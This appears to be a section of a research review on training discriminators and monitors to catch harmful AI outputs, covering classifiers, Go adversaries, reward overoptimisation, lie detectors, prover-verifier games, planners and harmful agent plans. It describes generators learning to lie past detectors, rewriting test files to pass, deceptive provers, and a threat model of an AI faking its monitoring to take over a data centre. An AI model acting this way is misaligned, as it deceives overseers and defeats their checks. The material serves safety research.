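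The team also tried to train a language model as the adversary, which is closer to the setup in the proposals for judging plans. They had no automatic way to check whether a passage was harmful, so they could only reward the model for passages on which two classifiers disagreed. Many of these passages were harmless ones that one classifier had wrongly flagged, and the model's outputs had little variety.

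### The threshold did most of the work

A classifier that rejects every sentence never misses an injury, so the researchers also had to measure how much filtering reduced quality. Raters compared the filtered system's sentences with the unfiltered generator's. If filtering did no damage, they would prefer the filtered sentences 50% of the time. The researchers chose the lowest threshold that kept this rate above 48% with 95% confidence. That threshold was about 0.2%, so the system discarded any sentence that the classifier gave more than roughly a 1 in 500 chance of being injurious.

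They then tested the classifiers on 100,033 new random passages, of which 2,447 were injurious.

| Classifier | Misses | False-alarm rate | Preference for filtered sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attacks | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| After handwritten attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| After paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| After software-assisted rewrites | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

Filtering with the first classifier cut the share of sentences describing an injury from about 2.4% to about 0.003%. The estimate for the last classifier was 0.002%, but the margin of error was far larger than the difference. The reliability on ordinary stories therefore came from the strict threshold, and adversarial training did not measurably improve it.

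Adversarial training could have changed the miss rate by too little to detect. Two misses in 2,447 injurious passages are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Confirming that a new classifier had halved the rate would take tens of thousands of injurious passages, and people might have to label around a million random passages to find that many.

### How long it took to find a failure

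Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. Ziegler and colleagues measured the average time contractors needed to produce an injurious passage that the classifier let through.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without software help | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With software help | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training doubled the time needed to find a failure, but a contractor using the software would still find about 18 in eight hours. The software also offset most of the gain from training, since breaking the final classifier with it took only slightly longer than breaking the first classifier without it.

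Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start rather than introduced by retraining.

The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier each attack had fooled. The worst attack on the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst on the final one only implied that somebody's father had died. But the contractors' instructions rewarded a low score, which pushed the contractors towards borderline cases. Members of the research team used other approaches and found more blatant failures. After the paper came out, one of them spent about 40 minutes constructing a passage in which a man dies instantly and gruesomely. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious,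 which was below the threshold.

### What the researchers made of it

In a 2022 podcast interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for a far lower failure rate. Ziegler thought they had made some gains against the kinds of attack they trained on, but had probably made little progress against some other kinds.

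The team later suspected that even these gains were partly superficial, because the classifier might have learned to recognise signs of the contractors' rewriting rather than injuries. In a follow-up check, it put the chance of injury below 50% for more than 99% of the held-out rewrites, although labellers had judged about two-thirds of them injurious. It could reject such passages only because the threshold for rejection was so low.

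The study isn't clear evidence that the loop fails, either. The classifier was small, and the team updated it only once during the software-assisted round, so contractors could keep reusing the same few tricks. More frequent retraining might have forced them to find new ones.

Ziegler also explained why the study needed two measurements. A deceptive AI system might behave well until it saw a sign that training was over, and the attack times are a rough guide to how well a safeguard would hold up in such unfamiliar conditions. The system might instead misbehave at random, so rarely that testing would probably miss it, and the results on random passages come closer to measuring that risk. The loop improved only the attack times.

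### Why plans are harder than stories

Labelling was fairly easy in this study. Two labellers disagreed on only 0.39% of the random test passages but 10.2% of the adversarial ones, and a third person could settle the disagreements. A third opinion wouldn't help with plans that nobody can judge. The four sentences given to the classifier also contained all the information needed to classify them, while the harm in the PocketOS deletion depended on how a cloud provider stored its backups.

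The strict threshold also did little damage to performance. The classifier flagged about a quarter of harmless passages, but most stories can continue in many equally good ways, so the generator could produce another continuation. Filan contrasted this with winning at Go, which requires steering towards a narrow set of outcomes. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that such a strict threshold would hurt performance more on tasks like that. Finding a useful plan for a difficult goal is probably more like winning at Go.

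Ziegler suggested that catastrophic plans might be easier to handle in one way. The catastrophes that worried Redwood most, such as an AI system taking over its data centre while faking the monitoring, require a long series of skilled and deliberate actions. A system is unlikely to do this by accident, whereas a classifier can easily miss an injury because it doesn't understand a sentence. Ziegler therefore wished the team had defined failure narrowly and trained the classifier to reject a wider class of outputs, to leave a safety margin.

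This argument supports training generators more than training discriminators, because a generator can avoid such a catastrophe by not attempting it, while a discriminator has to recognise an attempt that a skilled planner has disguised. The argument also doesn't cover simple accidents like the one at PocketOS.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

A more capable detector might make fewer mistakes for an attacker to find. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better, but thought developers would still face much the same situation. The game of Go offers a way to test this, because the best programs play far better than any person. These programs also rely on a neural network, similar to a discriminator, that judges how good a position is, and they lose games when its judgment is badly wrong.

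*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an adversary that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it had learned to create loops of stones that KataGo misjudged, which researchers call a cyclic attack.

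*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already implemented the first by adding positions from the cyclic attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of the attack-and-retrain loop, training a new adversary against each new version of the program. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the original design caused the vulnerability. They then trained further adversaries against each defended program.

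| Defence | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move, so none of these losses came from generally weak play. The retrained program also learned from past attacks. With enough search, it usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones, but the next adversary typically found a way to win.

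Most of the new attacks were variations on the cyclic one, with loops of a different size or different stones inside them. People find these about equally easy to defend against once they know the idea, but the programs didn't generalise from one variation to the next. The 91% in the table came from an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. Training that adversary took 6% of the computation used for the program it beat.

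Longer search helped against some attacks. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round program won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. The adversary that still won 42% at 65,536 positions had needed more training, but it used only 26% as much total computation as the program. A discriminator that used more computation on each plan might likewise stop the attacks that took less computation to train, but not all attacks.

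These results are discouraging because Go is a favourable case. Its rules are exact, the final score provides the ground truth, and the opponent has a limited set of moves, while plans have none of these advantages. However, the adversaries could run the defending program's network on any position, whereas an operator could give a generator much less access to its discriminator. The FAR.AI essay advises against relying on limited access, because people have broken many systems without such access.

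Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as retraining the program. They therefore suggested that training on a large and varied enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and proposed looking for ways to produce such a collection with less computation, including relaxed adversarial training. In an earlier essay, FAR.AI was less hopeful, giving a subjective probability of 20% that anyone would solve the general problem before AI transformed the world. It favoured designing oversight that still works when a checker has been fooled.

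### Attacks on newer language models

Later work on language models gives better evidence that adversarial training can help against unfamiliar attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The defender was the language model itself, which had to resist harmful requests, so the experiment didn't test a separate detector. The researchers then attacked the finished model with three established methods that adapt to their target.

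Two of the methods write prompts that people can read, the kind of attack the defence mainly addressed. Their success rates fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%, while the third method's fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. Under a competing defence, Self-RedTeam, the third method's success rate was slightly lower, at 23.4%, but the other two methods' rates were much higher, at 37.2% and 40.3%.

This is a larger improvement than Redwood's doubling of attack time, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The defence also helped against attack methods that were not used in training. It still worked best against the kind of attack it was designed for, and even the least successful method worked about once in 14 attempts. The strongest Go adversaries trained for hundreds of GPU-days or more against a single program, and an attacker who used that much compute against one language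 model might do considerably better than these three methods.

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) studies separate detectors for imposters among AI agents that deliberate about chess. The researchers evolved the imposters' strategies instead of relying on a fixed list, and released the strategies with 37,352 labelled examples. They consider realistic, evolved attacks necessary to show how brittle detectors are. If that is also true for detecting harmful plans, a discriminator's score on a stored set of old attacks will make it look safer than it is.

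## Experiments in which the generator learns from the discriminator

Redwood's generator never changed, so only people and their software searched for the classifier's mistakes. When developers use a discriminator's score as a reward, training also pushes the generator towards outputs that the discriminator misjudges, even if nobody intends it. Developers can freeze the discriminator during this training or keep updating it.

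### Overoptimising a frozen reward model

A reward model is a discriminator that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a generator is optimised to raise a reward model's score. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 90,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a generator against a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score.

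Both scores rose at first. After a certain point the small model's score kept climbing and the gold score fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, one for picking the best-scoring of n answers and one for reinforcement learning:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original generator. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved from the original. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it.

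Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks when the reward model picks from about 1,400 answers. If it picked from about 200 billion, its choice would be no better than a random answer. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

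Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful under more optimization. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance.

The gold score can fall only if the reward model's errors get worse as the answers become less like the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors alone can't explain the fall, because a higher score from the reward model would still mean a better answer on average, just less of an improvement than the score suggests.

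Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance and had almost the same gap between their two scores. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to use a small discriminator to judge a large generator. But the researchers tried only two sizes, and they considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

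The formula also gives a reason to update the discriminator. If developers retrain the reward model in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same, the gain becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

If the formula held exactly, four rounds would put the peak four times as far away and make it four times as high. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short. They derived it from their other results and didn't test it.

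Some newer methods train the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods, as measured by GPT-4's preferences, so removing the discriminator doesn't prevent overoptimisation. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, though another simple curve did about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so a developer can't use their curves to work out how many labels would make a discriminator safe to optimise against.

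### Overseers with known faults

A 2025 experiment used a simplified version of the party game Codenames to study overseers whose faults the researchers had chosen. A language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, gives a one-word clue that should point to six good words and away from four bad ones. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it reaches a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses.

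During training, the clue-giver's reward comes from an overseer, a separate program that estimates this score. One faulty overseer ignores two of the bad words. Another includes all of them but underestimates how similar two of them are to the clue. In some runs, the clue-giver also receives extra reward when the overseer overrates its clue. An oversight method that works even on a model rewarded for deceiving it is less likely to have succeeded by luck.

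The researchers tried two ways of helping the overseer. In the first, the clue-giver named the words it was aiming at, so the overseer only had to decide whether the program would guess all of them. In the second, the clue-giver still named its targets, but another model looked for bad words that the program would guess before one of them, and the overseer only had to judge that model's objections.

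| Help for the overseer | Overseer's fault | True score | True score with a reward for deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No fault | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| None | Ignores two bad words | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| None | Underrates two bad words | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Named targets | Ignores two bad words | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Named targets and a critic | Ignores two bad words | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Named targets and a critic | Underrates two bad words | 2.60 | 2.40 |

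When the unaided overseer ignored two bad words, the reward for deception cut the true score by more than a third. The overseer's estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, so someone watching it would hardly have noticed the damage. The fault also did damage in runs without the extra reward, where the true score levelled off while the overseer's estimate kept rising.

The critic almost cancelled the effect of ignoring words, because it brought up the words the overseer would have skipped. It helped less with the overseer that underrated words, which could reject a valid objection even after seeing it. A similar critic for plans might point out that the backups share a volume with the live data, but it couldn't make a reviewer understand why that matters.

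One reader of the study noted that the game is unusually favorable to critics. The best objection is always the bad word closest to the clue, so a critic can't win with a persuasive but wrong objection, though it might in an argument about a plan.

### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a learned discriminator instead of a program. They built about 65,000 examples in which an assistant is asked about background information it has, and each example includes a truthful answer and a lie that the information contradicts. In one example, a chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant's notes describe an app recommending unsuitable content to children.

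The detector was a simple classifier that read the internal activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples, for which they supplied the ground truth, and it then helped to label the rest. They assigned a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie. These values represent hurried labellers who prefer a pleasant lie unless the detector flags it, and they imply that such labellers choose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

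How often the generator lied after training depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught. When the generator learned by trying out its own answers, it ended up lying 8% of the time if the detector caught 95% of lies, and 93% of the time if the detector caught 57%. The lying rate changed abruptly at a catch rate of roughly 70–75%.

The generator still lied because it had learned which lies would get past the detector. With a catch rate of 70%, a lie chosen at random earns 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 on average, while telling the truth earns 1. Random lying earns less than telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies.

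Two other conditions favoured honesty. The first was training only on a fixed set of answer pairs. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates, probably because they could not try out lies and learn which ones were rewarded. The second was a strong KL penalty, which discourages the generator from moving away from its starting point. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

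Catching about 91% of lies instead of about 68% required raising the detector's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%. Developers who find false alarms annoying therefore have a reason to choose the settings with the lower catch rate, which teach a model to evade.

The evasion was also incomplete, because many of the successful lies scored below the threshold but well above honest answers. A stricter threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. A generator trained for longer, or against a stricter threshold, might produce lies that score closer to honest answers.

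It isn't clear how these results carry over to more capable models. Detectors that read activations tend to improve as models grow, but a larger model may also learn from fewer undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such strong KL penalties are practical in frontier training, where developers use weaker and weaker ones. Their starting models had also already been trained to be honest, which probably made them easier to keep honest.

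### A discriminator that keeps learning

Developers can also update the discriminator as the generator changes, as in a generative adversarial network. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a model that plays chords to accompany a live melody without seeing the upcoming notes. The model's main reward measures how well the chords fit the melody. The model learned to exploit this reward by repeating a few safe chords, and a musician who tried an earlier system of this kind had complained that it kept giving "the same two chords".

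To discourage this, the researchers added a discriminator that reads only the chords and estimates the probability D that they come from a collection of pop and folk songs. Its positive examples are the chord sequences in that collection. Its negative examples are sequences that the current generator has just played. The generator's total reward is

reward = fit with the melody + penalties for breaking rules − log(1 − D)

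The last term is about 0.7 when D is 0.5 and about 2.3 when D is 0.9. Repetitive chords fit the melody but don't resemble real songs, and realistic chords that ignore the melody lose the reward for fitting it.

To keep the discriminator from getting too strong for the generator to learn from, Wu and colleagues update it once for every five generator updates during the first 200 steps. After that, they update it only when the last term has averaged more than 1 over the three most recent generator updates. A value of 1 corresponds to a D of about 0.63, so the discriminator learns only once the generator has begun to fool it. It needed 67 updates during 1,000 generator updates.

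| Accompaniment | Fit with the melody | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Original chords from the songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

Fit is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and variety measures how many distinct patterns the chords contain. The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without making the fit worse. Twelve experienced musicians felt that the new model adapted faster and gave them more control than the earlier system, though that system differed in other ways, including its training data.

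The discriminator didn't prevent every kind of exploitation. When Wu and colleagues removed the penalties for breaking rules, the generator learned to produce sequences that weren't valid chords, even though the song collection contains nothing like them. A simple rule against invalid output fixed this. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward made the chords fit the melody less well, because it pushed the generator to favor realism over fit.

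Letting the discriminator read the melody as well as the chords didn't help either, and variety fell from 26.6 to 23.5. The researchers suspect that the discriminator had started to memorise particular songs. A discriminator for plans often needs more context to recognise harm, but with too few examples it could memorise that context too.

### Passing the test in the right way

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, applied a similar method to language models. Their generator has to satisfy an automatic test, such as a set of checks on a repaired program, and also produce something that resembles a set of example answers. Its reward is

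reward = (1 if the output passes the test, otherwise 0) × D

where D is again the discriminator's estimate that the output is one of the examples. The multiplication matters. A cheating answer that passes the test and has a D of 0.02 earns 0.02. If the two parts were added, it would earn 1.02, more than an honest failure could ever earn.

The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the test, because its score has no effect on outputs that fail. Half of the generated outputs in its training data are recent, and half are a random sample of everything that has passed since training began. As in an oversight league, the old samples keep it from forgetting earlier tricks. The researchers update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest outputs falls below 80%. Like the threshold in the music study, this keeps it from getting too far ahead of the generator.

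The clearest test of cheating was an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and return its solution together with the file that tested it. It was supposed to leave the test file alone, but it could also pass by rewriting it. The researchers kept a copy of the original test file to check which solutions were correct.

When the test was the only training signal, the model cheated in more than 96% of its answers, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1% and real accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The KL penalty kept Cundy and Gleave's models honest but failed here, probably because a cheating answer can reuse most of the words of an honest one. The discriminator scores the whole answer, so it could detect the altered test file.

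Cheating rose briefly, about 30 steps into training, and then fell. Damani and colleagues think that once cheating was common, the discriminator came to treat it as a sign of generated output. The formula for the best discriminator shows how this could work. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated. If half of the generator's passing answers cheat, an ideal discriminator that only uses whether an answer cheats gives cheating answers a D of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, and honest answers a D of about 0.64.

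But under the same formula, the discriminator stops discouraging cheating once the generator cheats as often as the examples do. When the generator cheats 10% of the time, both kinds of answer score 0.5. At 1%, a cheating answer would score about 0.91 and an honest one 0.48, so the discriminator would encourage more cheating. The measured rate of 1% is therefore lower than this theory predicts. Either the discriminator was also responding to something else, or training ended before cheating could return. In any case, rewarding a generator for resembling its examples gives it no lasting incentive to behave better than they do.

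The same study shows that such a discriminator may learn only superficial features of the examples. In a program repair task, the examples were fixes written by people, which usually change only a few lines. A generator trained on the discriminator's score alone learned to make small changes, but its fixes were not correct any more often. In another task, a discriminator given whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generated stories swung up and down during training. The researchers got steadier results by giving it summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

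### A helpful prover and a deceptive one

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a deliberately deceptive generator alongside a helpful one. Both generators, called provers, write solutions to problems with known answers. The discriminator, called the verifier, is a small model that learns to predict whether a solution is correct. Training rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the deceptive prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. This process repeats in rounds, so the verifier has to cope with better and better deceptions.

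Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check solutions under a time limit. Human accuracy rose on the helpful prover's solutions and fell on the deceptive prover's. Writing for a small verifier therefore made correct solutions easier for people to check, which matters because the verifier stands in for a person who is less capable than the generator. But the training also produced a model that was better at misleading people.

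Developers can discard the deceptive prover afterwards. They know which one it is because they set its reward, and they could set that reward because they knew the right answers. If nobody could judge the plans, developers couldn't reward the helpful prover for being right, and might reward it for being convincing instead.

In one untested proposal, developers would get labels without judging any answers by giving the adversary tasks that can't be solved honestly, such as programming problems that lack a crucial piece of information. Any solution that passes the tests must be a cheat or a lucky guess. The discriminator would learn to tell these from honest solutions to ordinary problems, perhaps by reading the adversary's internal states. Developers would then use the discriminator on a separate generator that has had little practice at cheating, so it should catch the generator's first clumsy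 attempts before the generator learns to make better ones.

This approach could fail if the separate generator cheats in ways the adversary never tried. The Go programs' trouble with new variations on an old attack suggests this is a serious risk. The discriminator might also learn to recognise answers to incomplete problems rather than learning to recognise cheating.

### Removing a fault or hiding it

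Training against a discriminator can remove a fault or teach the generator to hide it, and the discriminator's score looks much the same either way. The researchers could tell which had happened only because they had a measure that was not used in training, such as the true Codenames score or the original test file. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping an additional detector out of training to provide such a check. That is probably the best substitute when nobody knows the ground truth, but a detector built from similar data may miss the same faults as the one the generator has learned to evade.

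The frozen discriminators removed the fault when they caught nearly all of it, or when the generator had little chance to experiment. Otherwise the generator learned to produce the faults they missed. Updating the discriminator seems to help because the generator is no longer rewarded for a trick once it becomes common enough for the discriminator to recognise. The arithmetic puzzle is the best evidence for this, since almost all of the cheating disappeared instead of moving somewhere the original test file couldn't reveal it.

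It was a favourable case, though, because every cheat left a visible trace in the test file, which the discriminator read. The deletion call at PocketOS contained no such trace, so updating a discriminator that saw only calls like it wouldn't have helped. A rare fault may also survive, because a generator that cheats once in 100,000 plans gives the discriminator almost nothing to learn from.

Most of these discriminators also learned to detect something other than harm. The ones in the music and program-repair experiments learned to tell human work from a machine's. If such a discriminator judged plans, it would pass a harmful plan that resembled a person's, and might reject a safe one because no person could have thought of it. The lie detector and the small verifier learned to recognise falsehoods and wrong answers, which are closer to harm. But they would still have passed the design for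 the garage fusion generator, because it worked exactly as the model said it would.

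## Experiments on recognising plans that fail or do harm

Whether a plan is good depends on what happens when somebody carries it out, whereas a checker can judge a chord or a repaired program as it stands. Planners therefore rely on predictions, and a search for the plan with the best predicted outcome may find one whose prediction is wrong. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often this happens when the predictions come from a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after a sequence of actions.

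### Plans that exploit a world model

In the main experiments, the planner worked like this:

1. It drew 300 random sequences of 25 actions, divided into five blocks of five.
2. For each sequence, the world model predicted the state of the scene after every block. A state is a list of numbers that summarises an image.
3. The planner calculated how far the last predicted state was from the goal. This distance is the sequence's predicted cost.
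4. It kept the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost and adjusted its random draws so that the next 300 would resemble them.
5. After 30 rounds, it returned the average of the sequences it would now draw.

Tian and colleagues used 148 problems from a task called Wall, in which an agent has to get from one room to another through a door, and ran the current plan in a simulator after every round. The success rate reached 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. In one example, the world model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. Gao and colleagues found the same kind of overoptimisation with reward models.

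The planner often found a working plan and then replaced it with one that failed. Its final plan failed on 52% of the Wall problems that an earlier plan had solved. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. They identified the planners with this problem by carrying out the plans in a simulator. Nobody could safely test harmful plans by carrying them out in the real world.

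They also looked for a score that would identify failing plans without running them. No score had an AUROC above 0.63 on Wall or on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, barely better than chance. Scoring plans by how unusual their predicted final state was, compared with the training data, did no better (0.47 and 0.46), because the search had already selected plans whose predicted final states looked like success. Scores based on the actions, such as the share of actions outside the range of the training data, reached 0.63 on Wall but only 0.56 on Cube.

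Tian and colleagues could compare a failing plan with an earlier successful one for the same problem on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems. In every case, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost, so a supervisor that relied on the planner's predictions would have preferred it.

### Reading the actions back

The repair that worked best relied on the idea that a plan's actions should match the changes the world model predicts. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to estimate, from two consecutive states, the total of the five actions between them. It learned from the world model's training data, which record the actions actually taken. The network couldn't recover the individual actions, because many different blocks of five lead to the same next state.

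Suppose the planned actions in one block push the agent 10 units to the right in total, but the two predicted states look like the result of a 6-unit push. The mismatch is 4, and the penalty for that block is 4² = 16. The *round-trip check* averages these penalties over the plan and adds the result to the planner's cost:

new cost = predicted cost + λ × average squared mismatch

The weight λ puts the two terms on a comparable scale. When a failing plan's predicted cost is 0.2 lower than a good plan's, the check must add over 0.2 more to the failing plan's cost than to the good plan's to reverse their order.

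| Success rate | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best round of the ordinary search | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| Ordinary search, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| With the check, 30 rounds | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Ordinary search, 60 rounds | 28% | 64% | 75% |
| With the check, 60 rounds | 65% | 82% | 80% |

The check helped because it used information that the ordinary search had not optimised. The search was rewarded for bringing the predicted ending closer to the goal, but not for keeping the actions consistent with the predicted states. Comparing world models was less effective. Penalising disagreement among five of them raised success on Wall only to 61%, probably because most had learned the same mistake from the same data.

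Once the mismatch is part of the planner's objective, the planner optimises against the check too. Doubling the search from 30 to 60 rounds cut success on Wall from 76% to 65% but made little difference on the other two tasks. So the check still worked under moderate optimisation, but it was becoming less effective on Wall, where it had helped most. A planner that searched for much longer, or had learned how the check works, might find plans whose actions and predicted states agree but whose real outcome is different.

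The check can also reduce success where it isn't needed. On one task where the ordinary search rarely lost a working plan, success fell from 67% to 52% with the check, and on another it fell from 100% to 92%. Tian and colleagues recommend not adding the check to such planners. The check's task is also easier than a discriminator's, since it only has to improve the ranking of candidate plans for one problem, not decide whether any single plan is good.

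Tian and colleagues eventually traced the problem on Wall to faulty data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the training images but only one in the stored positions, so the world model underestimated how far an action would move the agent. Training on corrected positions raised the success rate to 82% without any check. Unlike this correction, the check worked without anyone having to find the fault first.

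This kind of check can't find a fact that is missing from the prediction. A network inferring the PocketOS agent's action from the result the agent expected would have output "a deletion", which was what the agent had planned, so there would have been no mismatch.

### Harmful steps in household plans

A failed plan on Wall harms nobody, because the agent only ends up in the wrong room. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could recognise household robot plans that would do harm. They took 750 ordinary plans from VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them.

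Fifty of the harmful plans were direct, such as putting papers on a stove and switching the stove on, and took four to six actions. The other 41 took six to 13 actions, and their harm became clear only when the steps were combined. In one, the robot pours detergent into a glass, puts the detergent back, and later pours the contents of the glass into the coffee maker. In the easy plans, the harmful actions came one after another at the beginning or end. In the medium plans, two to four harmless steps separated the harmful actions, and in the hard plans, at least five did. The researchers ran the finished plans in the simulator to confirm that a robot could carry them out.

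Altaweel and colleagues had six language models judge the plans. They gave the models instructions but no special training, so the results show what a general-purpose model can do before it is trained as a discriminator. In the simplest version, a model read the whole plan and a full description of the home.

| Judge | Harmful plans missed | Flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 4.5% | 7.1% |
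| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.3% | 7.6% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 46.8% | 8.6% |
| Phi-4 | 49.3% | 9.7% |

These figures combine direct and spread-out harms. The three weakest judges did fairly well on the easy plans but missed more as the harmful steps moved further apart. Removing irrelevant objects from the description of the home improved their detection by up to about 30% on the medium and hard plans, so those objects caused part of their difficulty.

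In the full PROTEA method, the judge checks one action at a time. A second call to the language model updates a description of the home after each action, so the judge has a record that the glass contains detergent when the robot picks it up again. This helped the weaker judges, but the stronger ones missed about as many harmful plans as before and raised more false alarms. The share of flags that were wrong rose from 7% to 31% for Grok-3-mini and from 4% to 25% for GPT-OSS-120B. These judges flagged a robot for merely approaching a rubbish bin, or for throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous.

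Judging every step also creates more opportunities for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly objects to 1% of harmless steps, independently of one another, it will stop a harmless 30-step plan 26% of the time. For a 1,000-step plan, a false alarm is almost certain.

The judges had the most trouble with plans that lose something important, such as keys, a wallet or a phone. In one example, the robot throws away a box with medicine still inside. Throwing away a box is ordinary, so a judge can recognise the harm only by keeping track of what is in the box and knowing that somebody needs it.

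### Harm divided among innocent-looking steps

Coding agents give an attacker more ways to split a harmful action across several requests. A user might ask an agent for a function that returns the text of a delete command, then for another that returns the name of the computer's top folder, and then ask it to join the two outputs and run them as a command. The last request mentions neither deletion nor the folder.

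*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 tasks, averaging about 12 steps each, in which the steps look legitimate separately but do harm together. Agents carried out the harm in 20% to 83% of tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. One model did so in 58% of tasks in Claude Code and 75% in another tool, so its training alone did not determine the result.

Feng and colleagues also tested four guard models, which are discriminators trained to flag unsafe text. Given only the first step of each task, the guards flagged fewer than 5% of the tasks, which is understandable because a first step may look no different from honest work. Given all the steps, they still flagged no more than 27%. The guards received only the task descriptions, and a guard that also received the agent's actions might do better.

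Another language model labelled the outcomes in the study, and it was given the attacker's objective along with each record. This made labelling much easier than a guard's job. Someone who knows that the goal is to delete the whole disk can look for the pieces of that command, while a guard has to work out which of many possible harms the pieces might together cause.

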